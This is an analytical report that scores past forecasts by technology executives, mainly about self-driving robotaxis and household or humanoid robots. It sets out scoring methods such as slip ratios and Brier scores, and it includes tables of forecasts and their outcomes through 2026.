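# How accurate were founders' and executives' forecasts about robots, self-driving cars and conversational AI?

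## How a company leader's forecast can be scored

For decades, founders and chief executives of technology companies have often said in public when a new machine will arrive, such as a robot that does housework, a driverless car or a computer that can hold a conversation. Most of the dates they named in the 2000s and 2010s have now passed, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened. Insiders, meaning founders, chief executives or senior managers of companies that build the technology in question, see work that outsiders do not, but they also have products to sell and investors to keep.

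The usual account is that founders and executives expected robots and self-driving cars too early and conversational AI too late. (Conversational AI is software that people use by speaking or writing ordinary language, from speech recognition to chatbots.) Testing that account requires many decisions about what counts, and those decisions can change the result. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had experts grade 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The average mark was 0.76 out of 1. For the same forecasts, counting every one that was at least half right gave 81%, and counting every one that pointed to a still-promising line of research gave 89%.

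### What makes a statement a forecast

A forecast has a speaker, the day it was made, a milestone and a date for that milestone. The milestone is the predicted event, and the speaker has to state it precisely enough for someone else to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* collects old forecasts that are this precise and others that aren't. A measurement can settle the 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would be 380 parts per million by 2000. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to score because it is unclear, for example, whether a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else would qualify. Another forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of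 people.

Company leaders' statements are harder to score because they are mostly about the leaders' own plans. For an imaginary robot maker in 2010, "Our robots will be in a thousand homes by the end of 2015" is a forecast. "We want to be in a thousand homes by 2015" is a goal, "I'd love to see that by 2015" is a hope, and a figure of a thousand units in the sales department's plan is a sales target. A manager may set a target high to make people work harder, so missing it does not show that the manager believed something false. These distinctions are imperfect, because leaders know that an audience hears a dated goal as a promise, and "we will launch in 2015" mixes a belief about the technology with a decision about the business. They still have to rest on the wording, because the speaker's private belief is not on record.

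A scorer also has to decide how to treat hedged forecasts. Kott and Perconti turned statements of the form "it is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" into plain assertions that X will be available by 2020. This makes the forecasts easier to grade, but it attributes more confidence to the speakers than they expressed. For executives, it seems fairer to leave forecasts that say "could" or "might" out of the count, and to report any condition, such as regulatory approval, next to the verdict.

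### Horizon, slip and open forecasts

The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it names. The slip is the time between the date named and the date on which the milestone arrived, and it is negative if the milestone came early. The slip ratio compares the time the milestone really took with the time the forecaster allowed:

slip ratio = (date reached − date of forecast) ÷ (date named − date of forecast)

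Suppose a founder says in 2010 that a product will be on sale in 2015, and it goes on sale in 2025. The horizon is 5 years and the slip is 10 years. The product took 15 years instead of the predicted 5, so the slip ratio is 15 ÷ 5 = 3. A ratio of 1 means the product was on time, and a ratio below 1 means it was early.

Scoring a forecast requires both the delay in years and the ratio of actual to predicted time, because the ratio alone can make a long delay look small or a short one look large. A forecast with a fifty-year horizon that is ten years late has a ratio of only 1.2. If an executive promises in November to deliver something by the end of December and delivers it a year late, the ratio is about 7.

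Many milestones have never arrived at all. A forecast whose date has passed with the milestone still unmet is an open forecast, and only a minimum slip is known for it. It is tempting to leave such cases out, since they have no final number. Here are five invented forecasts, all from 2010 and all for 2015, as they would stand in December 2026:

| Forecast | Milestone reached | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
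| A | 2014 | 0.8 |
| B | 2016 | 1.2 |
| C | 2018 | 1.6 |
| D | not yet | at least 3.2 |
| E | not yet | at least 3.2 |

Without D and E, the average ratio is 1.2 and one forecast in three met its deadline, so the forecaster looks slightly optimistic. But leaving them out removes the two worst forecasts. With D and E included, the average is at least 2.0 and rises every year they stay open, while the share on time falls to one in five. The median (the middle value) is a better measure here than the average because it stays at 1.6 whatever happens to D and E.

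The same mistake can also bias the score in the opposite direction. Suppose someone in 2015 made several forecasts for 2050, and one of them came true in 2025. That forecast closes early, with a ratio of about 0.3, while the others are not due for decades. Anyone who counts only the closed forecast will conclude that the speaker was far too cautious. This matters for conversational AI, where the interesting claim is that people expected things too late. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle first, and checking forecasts that are still partly unresolved was among the top priorities.

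### Hit rates, bias and calibration

The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of forecasts whose milestone arrived by the deadline. Used alone, it favors distant deadlines, since a leader who gives every technology until 2100 will hardly ever miss. Kott and Perconti cite earlier research that counts a forecast as successful only if the event fell within 30% of the horizon on either side of the date named, which is a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. For a forecast made in 2010 for 2015, that means arrival between mid-2013 and mid-2016. Under this rule, about 38–39% of technology forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones, so a company leader who is wrong most of the time may be no worse than other forecasters.

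Giving partial credit can also raise a score. The yearly State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, lists 69 graded predictions with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit earns half a point. For the 2025 edition alone, which had two hits and five partial hits out of ten, the score rises from 20% to 45%. Strict grading can produce very low scores. The programmer Dan Luu gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil 7%, and listed the optimistic "rounding up" of facts among the habits behind Kurzweil's predictions.

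Bias is a consistent tendency to name dates that are too early or too late, and slips alone are enough to measure it. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance, about 80% should come true. A forecaster can be biased about dates and still be well calibrated. Suppose a chief executive names ten dates and is two years late on all of them, which is a clear bias toward early dates. If she had given each date only a 10% chance, and the events were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss all ten about one time in three (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.35). If she had said 90% each time, ten misses would be next to impossible for a calibrated forecaster.

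Executives almost never give a probability with their forecasts. Open Philanthropy found the same gap in most of the long-range forecasting exercises it looked at, where forecasters gave no degree of confidence or used words like "likely". Most executives' forecasts therefore can't be strictly scored for calibration, but we can still measure how often they came true and how far off their dates were. Even the hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the speaker meant by a date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that some people "predict" the year by which an event is more likely than not, while others predict the year by which it is almost certain. A leader who means the first should miss about half the time, but that would be a poor record for one who means the second. A hit rate far below 50% is bad in both cases.

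When a forecaster gives probabilities, the standard measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. The probability p is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is (p − o)², and the score for a set of forecasts is the average of their scores.

Suppose an executive gives a 90% chance that a robot will be on sale by the end of the year, and a 60% chance that a rival will have one too. Neither happens. The scores are 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.6² = 0.36, which average 0.585. Lower scores are better, and someone who had answered 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25.

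The error is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose the executive believes that the chance is 70%. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. However, as Open Philanthropy notes, people who answer easy questions get better scores than people who answer hard ones. Comparing two forecasters is therefore fair only if they faced the same questions or equally hard ones.

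### Demonstration, product or scale

A forecaster can be right about one stage of a new technology and badly wrong about another. A technology meets a demonstration milestone when it works once in front of an audience, a product milestone when a customer can buy or use it, and a scale milestone when it is in mass use. For example, a hypothetical founder says in 2015 that robots will fold laundry by 2020. A robot folds a shirt on stage in 2018, a folding robot goes on sale in 2024, and by the end of 2026 hardly any household owns one. The forecast has a slip ratio of 0.6 for the demonstration milestone, which means the founder was too cautious, and 1.8 for the product milestone. The scale milestone is still unmet, so its ratio will be 2.2 or more.

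Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived when a prototype had passed its tests, when it was offered for sale, or when it was in operational use, "even if experimental", whichever came first. They recommend this kind of test over measures of adoption because adoption depends on market conditions as well as the technology's maturity. That makes sense for armies, since a working weapon may sit unused until there is a war. It suits company leaders less well, because they usually promise something that customers will be able to have, and judging the market is a large part of their job.

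Cars need a finer vocabulary. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industries, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) gives short descriptions of them:

- At Level 2 the system handles steering and speed together, and the driver has to supervise all the time.
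- At Level 4 the system does all the driving under defined conditions, such as certain streets or certain weather, and needs no human to step in to keep things safe.
- At Level 5 it does all the driving wherever and whenever a human could.

Whether a forecast about self-driving cars counts as correct often depends on whether it meant Level 4 or Level 5. "Cars will drive themselves by 2020" might mean a taxi in one sunny suburb or a car that can cross a continent in winter. The robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, are at Level 4, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, describes Level 5 as hard to achieve. Even "Level 4" means little unless the operating conditions are given. SAE International notes in the 2021 edition of the standard that airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago.

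For most purposes, the milestone that matters is a driverless service, meaning paid rides in a car with no one at the wheel or supervising from another seat. The service may still use remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a stuck car but don't drive it continuously. The 2021 standard allows a remote assistant at Levels 4 and 5, but a system that depends on a remote person being ready to take over is at Level 3.

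### Two traps in collected quotations

Most of what people know about executives' forecasts comes from collections of quotations, which include famous failures more readily than dull successes, such as a manager correctly predicting that a product would ship in two years. *Take off or trough?*, an article on better forecasting by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, opens with failed forecasts. Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen expected driverless cars by 2020 or sooner, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 expected a machine with human-level intelligence within three to eight years, and *PC Magazine* expected iPhone sales to plummet. Open Philanthropy found that writers who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it doesn't work list disastrous ones.

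Some forecasts are more likely than others to be available for scoring, even before anyone compiles a list. AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts in a field, and that short-term predictions are more likely to be recorded. Both effects bias the recorded forecasts toward early dates. The record also omits technologies that nobody foresaw, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation of their own study. This is a particular problem for the claim that language AI surprised its makers, because if they made no forecast in 2015, there is no slip ratio to calculate.

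Scoring every forecast on a list fixed in advance avoids selection bias. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. Fewer than half arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communication did. A handful of chosen failures would not have shown that difference. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecards also use a list fixed in advance. Most executives have no such list, so the hit rate in a set of their quotations describes only those quotations, and it probably makes the speakers look worse than they were.

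The meaning of a milestone can also change after the forecast. SAE International, for example, dropped "self-driving" from its standard because people used it for a car with no driver present, a car whose user is not doing the driving, and a car whose system does any part of the driving. The standard dates only from January 2014, so a leader who spoke in 2012 could not have had its levels in mind. A change in meaning can help the forecaster if a company later declares a weaker version of its promise fulfilled, or hurt if critics demand more once a machine reaches the milestone. Sometimes people never agreed on the meaning at all. AI Impacts quotes two researchers whom an interviewer had asked about machines as good as humans. Pei Wang took the question to be about machines that process information on roughly the same principles as people, while Nils Nilsson wanted to make it about machines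 that could do around 80% of human jobs.

### The scoring rule

These choices hold for every forecast from here on:

- A statement counts if an identifiable insider made it in public, with a checkable milestone and a date. Goals, hopes, sales targets and statements with "could" or "might" stay out of the count, though they may still be worth telling.
- "In 2015" and "by 2015" both run to 31 December 2015. A range runs to its later end, so "five to ten years" means ten.
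- The milestone keeps the meaning that the words had on the day of the forecast. If they leave the stage unclear, the product milestone decides; for cars without a driver, that is a driverless service open to the paying public. Where another fair reading would change the verdict, both verdicts appear.
- A forecast is a hit if the milestone arrived by the deadline, late if it arrived afterwards, and open if it had not arrived by December 2026. Partial credit does not exist. Open forecasts stay in the count with their minimum slip, and forecasts not yet due get no verdict.
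- An early arrival is a hit, but its negative slip counts as evidence that the speaker expected the technology too late.

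## What car and technology executives said about self-driving cars

Google started work on self-driving cars in 2009, and its leaders were among the first to predict when they would arrive. In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on such cars at Google's headquarters, co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that they could count on one hand the years until ordinary people would experience one. Over the next five years, nearly every large carmaker also named a date, most often between 2018 and 2021.

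Fear of competitors was a major reason for the early forecasts. For *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?*, Griffith (2016) interviewed people across the industry. All of them insisted that driverless cars were coming, but predictions of when ranged from 2017 to 2050. One executive told Griffith that nobody wanted to get "iPod-ed like the music industry". General Motors (GM) had just paid $1 billion for Cruise, a self-driving startup with 40 employees. Carmakers wanted investors to see that they were keeping up with Silicon Valley, so their leaders had a reason to name an early year whatever their engineers believed. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, didn't name a year. He told shareholders only that it would take "some years, not decades", which is too vague to score.

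### Sixteen forecasts and their outcomes

The table below leaves out Elon Musk, who made enough forecasts to need a separate record. Announced plans count as forecasts, because a company that announces a launch is telling customers and investors to expect it. Forecasts about driverless cars in general came true in October 2020, when Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened its driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, to the paying public. A forecast about a company's own product came true only if that company delivered it.

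| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Horizon (years) | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | Sept 2012 | Ordinary people can ride within five years | 5 | Late (Oct 2020) | 1.6 |
| Justin Rattner, Intel | Oct 2012 | Driverless cars available within ten years | 10 | Hit as a service; open as a car to buy | 0.8; at least 1.4 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | Aug 2013 | Nissan sells self-driving cars by 2020 | 7.4 | Open | at least 1.8 |
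| Wolfgang Epple, Jaguar Land Rover | Oct 2014 | Fully autonomous driving within ten years | 10 | Hit as a service; open as a car to buy | 0.6; at least 1.2 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | Feb 2015 | Fully autonomous cars on the market within five years | 5 | Late as a service; open as a car to buy | 1.1; at least 2.4 |
| Wang Jing, Baidu | Dec 2015 | Baidu's self-driving cars in commercial use within three years | 3 | Late (Aug 2022) | 2.2 |
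| Harald Krüger, BMW | May 2016 | A self-driving BMW, the iNext, in 2021 | 5.6 | Open | at least 1.9 |
| Lior Ron, Otto | June 2016 | Otto's self-driving trucks on the market in under five years | 5 | Open | at least 2.1 |
| Delphi and Mobileye | Aug 2016 | Their joint Level 4 system ready for carmakers in 2019 | 3.4 | Open | at least 3.1 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | Sept 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | 5 | Open | at least 2.0 |
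| John Zimmer, Lyft | Sept 2016 | Private car ownership all but over in big US cities by 2025 | 9.3 | Open | at least 1.1 |
| Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | Oct 2016 | The driverless car, "probably" in 2025 | 9.2 | Hit as a service; open as a car to buy | 0.4; at least 1.1 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | Jan 2017 | A Level 4 Ford with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | 5 | Open | at least 2.0 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Oct 2017 | Fully autonomous cars on the road within four years | 4 | Hit as a service; open as a car to buy | 0.7; at least 2.3 |
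| Dan Ammann, GM | Nov 2017 | GM runs driverless rides at scale in big cities in 2019 | 2.1 | Late as a small service (June 2022); open at scale | 2.2; at least 4.3 |
| John Krafcik, Waymo | May 2018 | Waymo opens a driverless service in Phoenix in 2018 | 0.6 | Late (Oct 2020) | 3.7 |

Ghosn gave the 2025 date to the news site TechCrunch, and Fields gave the 2021 date to the broadcaster CNBC. Emerj's *The Self-Driving Car Timeline* quotes both. Zimmer made his forecast in an essay, Ammann made his to investors, and Krafcik made his on stage at Google's annual developer conference.

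On the first reading in each row, four of the sixteen forecasts are hits, five came late and seven are still open. The median slip ratio is at least 1.8, so the typical forecast needed at least 80% more time than the executive allowed. Only three forecasts (Rattner's, Huang's and Fields's first) were off by no more than 30% of their horizon, early or late. That is 19%, about half the rate in the research that Kott and Perconti cite for technology forecasts of up to ten years. The comparison is rough because sixteen remembered statements are a small and probably unflattering sample.

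None of the nine forecasts executives made about their own companies' launches came true, but four of their seven forecasts about driverless cars in general or their effects did. This is partly because a forecast about the whole field can come true if any company succeeds, while Ford's forecast depended on Ford succeeding. Three of the four forecasts that came true also had nine or ten years to do so.

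Some companies launched a product on time but without a feature they had promised. BMW put the iNext on sale in 2021, as planned, under the name iX, but it could not drive itself. Elmar Frickenstein, who ran BMW's work on autonomous driving, had said in 2017 that BMW should have Level 3 cars by 2021. (At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver has to take over when asked.) BMW began selling one in Germany in March 2024, which gives a slip ratio of about 1.5. Waymo opened a ride service in Phoenix in December 2018, just before Krafcik's deadline, but with trained drivers at the wheel. Krafcik had described a car arriving with nobody in the driver's seat, so the forecast counts as late.

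Several of the unresolved forecasts will never be resolved because the programs behind them ended. Uber bought Otto in 2016 and closed its truck program two years later. In 2022, Ford shut down Argo AI, the company building its self-driving system.

The executives who stated goals did no better. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in March 2015 that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driver's license in four and a half years. The startup nuTonomy aimed to run self-driving taxis in ten cities by 2020 and did not come close. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said a car that could drive itself on the highway by 2021 was "our ambition", but Volvo has not sold one. Leaving these three goals out of the count makes the industry's record look slightly better than it was.

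### Brooks's count of zero

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) reprints a chart of twenty forecasts that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due by January 2026, and Brooks counts none of those as met, either on time or later.

Waymo's taxis had by then carried paying passengers without a driver for more than five years, but Brooks does not count them as self-driving, because Waymo, Cruise and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox all relied on remote staff whom a car could call when it was stuck. He concedes that these staff give only high-level commands and don't take the wheel as a driver would, but in his view a Level 4 car was supposed to need no such help. The companies don't publish how often their cars call for help, and Brooks repeats a common belief that it happens every few miles. Two years earlier, in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about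 AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he had also said that no self-driving cars had been deployed.

His best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but to ask a person for confirmation in some cases. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections across the city. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks counts three groups of people behind the service: customer agents who talk to passengers, a second team that gives the cars instructions, and gig workers who close doors that passengers have left open.

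This evidence shows that the cars depend on people, but it does not make the executives' forecasts false, because few executives had promised a car that would never need help. SAE International's standard, described in the previous section, allows a remote assistant at Level 4. Fields promised that "the passenger will never need to take control", which does not rule out help from staff in a control room. In January 2017, three months after naming 2025, Ghosn presented a Nissan system in which people in a call center would guide cars past obstacles that the cars could not handle on their own. California's 2018 rules for cars without a driver also required a communication link to a remote operator.

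The sixteen forecasts in the table come from much the same years and the same kind of speaker as the twenty in the chart, so they can show how much depends on this one choice:

| Test | Hits | Late | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remote assistance allowed | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Driverless service with remote assistance allowed | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| As in the row above, but general forecasts about "driverless cars" need a car to buy | 0 | 4 | 12 |

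Allowing remote assistance changes nine of the sixteen verdicts. The other seven stay the same because either the company never launched the product or the predicted change in how people travel never happened.

The last row gives a stronger reason for a low score than the one about remote staff. Brooks points out that people first imagined self-driving cars as family cars and only later as a taxi service. Ghosn and Epple worked for companies that sell cars to private buyers, so their listeners had good reason to expect a car they could own. Huang spoke only of fully autonomous cars "on the road", and his forecast is the clearest hit in the table. A fair count is therefore between one and four hits out of sixteen, which is poor.

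In 2018, Brooks predicted that fifty big US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In the mid-2026 post, he loosened the test by counting services with remote operators toward the fifty. This makes the forecast easier to prove wrong, but he still expects it to hold. He continues to exclude services with a safety driver in a front seat, which rules out most of what Tesla had put on the road by then.

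Remote assistance matters more for the business of robotaxis than for the definition of self-driving. Robotaxis were originally attractive because they would save the driver's wages, but paying remote assistants, cleaners and tow-truck drivers reduces that saving. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as asking whether the economics work at scale. If they don't, robotaxis will not reach the mass use that Zimmer and others expected, even though some forecasts about the product came true.

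### Executives who were cautious or changed their minds

Some insiders were more careful at the time. Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, said that nobody in the car or computer industries was "even close" to Level 5. Emerj reports that in 2016 Pratt thought it very likely that several companies would have Level 4 cars in specific areas within a decade. That forecast came true years early, since Waymo, Cruise and Baidu were all selling driverless rides by August 2022.

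Urmson had also become more careful. At a conference in Texas in March 2016, he said that newspaper estimates ranged from three to 30 years and that both ends were partly right, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. In 2019, by then head of the startup Aurora, he expected small fleets within about five years and a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Krafcik said in November 2018 that driverless cars would take decades to become common and might never cope with every kind of weather. That was realistic, but six months earlier he had been too optimistic about his own company when he promised the Phoenix service within the year.

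Others scaled back their forecasts as the deadlines approached. Ford's board replaced Fields in May 2017, four months after the interview with CNBC. According to Wolf Street's *What Ford’s New Guy Said about the Future of Self-Driving Cars*, the shares had lost nearly 40% in Fields's three years in charge. The next chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in April 2019, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." He still expected a fleet in 2021, but only for narrow uses in a limited area. Cruise, where Ammann had become chief executive, acknowledged its delay much closer to its deadline. In mid-2019, with about five months of a 25-month forecast left, Ammann announced that Cruise needed more testing and would not launch by the end of the year.

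In 2016, a technical background would have been a poor guide to whose forecasts to believe. Pratt and Urmson are engineers, but so is Anthony Levandowski, who had spent six years on Google's cars before founding Otto with Ron, and Otto's trucks never reached the market. A somewhat better sign is whether the forecaster considered where the car would work. Pratt and Urmson both distinguished a first service in an easy place from later expansion to everywhere else. But Fields also limited his promise to "a predefined area", and Ford did not keep it.

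It would have been more useful to ask whether a company had already carried a member of the public on an open road without a driver. Google did so in October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel. None of the carmakers in the table had done this when their leaders named 2020 or 2021. Google's car company, Waymo, was also the first to open a driverless service, so this test would have identified the right company. It would not have given the right date, because the public service opened five years after Mahan's ride, and Waymo missed its own eight-month forecast by 21 months.

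### What arrived, and when

After a driverless service opened in Phoenix in October 2020, the next ones opened in 2022. Cruise began charging for night-time rides in San Francisco in June, and Baidu's Apollo Go started driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and California suspended Cruise's permit. Brooks writes that the company was "not entirely forthcoming" about the accident. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and GM closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

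Waymo's paid rides doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 by March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The company has not published a higher figure since. On 17 November 2026 a spokesperson still said "over half a million trips each week", according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, although weekly driverless miles had risen by about half since the second quarter, to 6 million. In November Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter puts Waymo's territory at 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, while Aguilar Prieto (2026) puts it at 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

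Waymo's cars still can't do everything a human taxi driver can. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Potter reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, and that this was the second time that year it had stopped them in California. Waymo issued two recalls that month to address this fault and another, in which cars didn't stay stopped when a police officer signaled them to.

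Waymo's forecasts about its next cities have been much more accurate than the forecasts of the 2010s. It promised to open in Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. For 2026 it promised Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and Brooks, a critic of the industry, thought in January that it had a good chance of opening in all five. The company's funding announcement, Waymo (2026), mentions the launch in Miami, and the other four followed in February. Some of them started small, and San Antonio opened to everyone only on 14 October, as Waymo announced that day. Predicting another city is easier than predicting the first, because the company has done the work before and can see what is left. Predicting the number of rides is harder. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in February that she expected 1 million paid rides a week during 2026, according to Sherwood News' *Waymos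 now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The last published figure is about half that, and the forecast period ends on 31 December.

Zoox is the only other American company that Brooks takes seriously. At the start of 2026 it offered free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied and been accepted. By mid-2026 its San Francisco area had grown, but Brooks still did not regard the service as open to the public.

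China has services on a similar scale. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and plans to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock-exchange filing, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). It runs paid driverless rides in several of China's largest cities. Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in July, according to a Chinese analysis of Pony.ai's results, 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometers in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). In some of those cities, such as London, it is only testing.

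Brooks's question about money is still unanswered in China too. Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn more than they cost to run, but 虎嗅网 notes that the surplus does not pay for research, headquarters or expansion into new cities. The company lost 328 million yuan in the quarter, even by an accounting measure that excludes some costs.

Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together have about nine thousand vehicles. The people who said in 2016 that self-driving cars were all hype were wrong, but the industry is tiny compared with what executives expected. In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced that up to 20,000 Jaguars would join Waymo's fleet within the first two years of production, enough for about a million trips on a typical day. Several years after that target date, Waymo provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7% of the forecast. It operates roughly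 one in 58,000 of the cars in the United States, based on the total of about 260 million in Brooks's scorecard.

Human drivers still give most Lyft rides, and people in big American cities still own cars. Driverless family cars, which several carmakers had announced for 2020 or 2021, are the furthest behind schedule. Ghosn's first date for one passed almost six years ago, and Nissan has yet to sell one.

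## What robot makers said about humanoids and household robots

In June 2005, Toyota officials said the company intended to start selling robots in 2010 that would receive visitors, help raise children and nurse the sick. They wanted a price between 100,000 yen (about $900 at the time) and several hundred thousand yen, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *By 2010, Toyota will fetch tea and tidy your home* (2005). Toyota has still not sold a household robot that does these jobs.

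Toyota soon became more careful. In December 2007 it showed reporters a two-legged robot that played the violin, and said it aimed to put such robots to "practical use" in the early 2010s (Toyota, 2007). Its president, Katsuaki Watanabe, said two to three years of trials would come first, to "see what kind of business possibilities they present" (ENN, *Toyota aims to put robots to use early next decade*). By November 2011 the robots it presented included devices that helped people with weak or paralyzed legs walk and keep their balance (Toyota, 2011). Another machine lifted patients in and out of bed, but Toyota had tested it only on healthy volunteers and shelved it after discovering that frail people needed a gentler touch. Toyota wouldn't tell the Los Angeles Times (2018) when consumers could buy a home helper.

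### Who named the dates

The table lists prominent dated statements about household robots and humanoids from 1999 to 2014, including those that the scoring rule leaves out.

| Speaker | Date | Statement | Kind of statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshitada Doi, Sony | 1999 | Every household could have two or three entertainment robots in ten years | "Could" | Did not happen |
| Japan Robot Association | 2000 | Household robots will be a 1.5 trillion yen market by 2010 | Trade-body forecast | Far too high |
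| Japan's industry ministry | 2004 | Humanoids will be common in middle-class homes by 2010 | Government hope | Did not happen |
| Toyota | June 2005 | Toyota sells household helpers in 2010 | Insider forecast | Open; slip ratio at least 3.8 |
| Japan's industry ministry | 2005 | Humanoids will do general work in public facilities by 2018 | Government forecast | Did not happen by 2018 |
| South Korea's information ministry | 2006 | A robot in every home by 2013 | Government hope | Did not happen |
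| Katsuaki Watanabe, Toyota | Dec 2007 | Toyota's robots in practical use, including in homes, soon after 2010 | Goal | Not in homes |
| SoftBank | June 2014 | The humanoid Pepper on sale in February 2015 | Insider forecast | Late (June 2015); slip ratio 1.4 |

Only Toyota's 2005 plan and SoftBank's launch date count as insider forecasts about humanoids and household robots, whereas car and technology executives made sixteen about self-driving cars. Ministries and a trade association gave most of the bold dates for household robots, while the companies that built the robots more often talked about their hopes.

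Doi, who created Sony's robot dog AIBO, hedged his ten-year forecast with "could", according to the summary in Davis (1999), *Interview With AIBO Creator*. Sony discontinued AIBO in 2006, three years before the forecast period ended. The company also built QRIO, a small robot that walked on two legs and danced. Time's *THIS ONE'S NO DOG* called it "more of a corporate showpiece than an actual product" and said it would probably cost about as much as a BMW.

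Honda gave no dates in its statements about ASIMO, the best-known humanoid of the period. In 2008 a spokeswoman told Computerworld that ASIMO would "someday" help people in their homes. Six years later, in Wallpaper's *Next generation*, its chief engineer, Satoshi Shigemi, called a household assistant the "ultimate vision" and compared it to a schoolchild who starts to help around the house. By then Honda had been working on walking robots for 28 years. Honda (2022) still expected it to "take some time" before humanoids became part of everyday life. Its current target, the 2030s, is for avatar robots, which a person controls from a distance.

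Governments were bolder. Japan's industry ministry wanted robots to become as important to the country as cars and consumer electronics, and spent $28 million on developing them in 2004, according to MIT Technology Review's *Humanoids for the Home* (2004). Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, made South Korea's target famous by repeating it in the article "A Robot in Every Home". In the passages that Econlib (2006) quotes, Gates cites other people's dates but gives none of his own. He expected the new machines to be specialized and to look nothing like the two-legged robots of science fiction. He was right about that, since the best-selling household robot was a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner.

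### The 1.5 trillion yen market

The Japan Robot Association, which represents the country's robot makers, published its forecast in 2000 in a strategy report for a "robot society". It expected household robots to be worth 1.5 trillion yen a year by 2010 and 4.1 trillion by 2025. When Komatsu (2004), in *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology*, examined the forecast for a Japanese government institute, home robots brought in about 5 billion yen a year. The market would have had to grow 300-fold in seven years:

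required yearly growth = (1,500 ÷ 5)^(1/7) − 1 ≈ 1.26, or 126%

In other words, sales had to more than double every year, seven times in a row.

The market in 2010 was probably no larger than worldwide consumer spending on household robots in 2017, which the Los Angeles Times reported as $2.1 billion. That was 235 billion yen at the 2017 exchange rate of about 112 yen to the dollar.

minimum error = 1,500 ÷ 235 ≈ 6.4

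The association's forecast for 2010 was 6.4 times what the whole world spent in 2017, a difference of 1.26 trillion yen. The true error was probably larger, because the forecast appears to concern Japan alone and the market was smaller in 2010 than in 2017. The two figures may not cover the same products, since the association also included robots for security, education and therapy. But even if the 2017 figure left out half the market, the forecast would still be more than three times too high.

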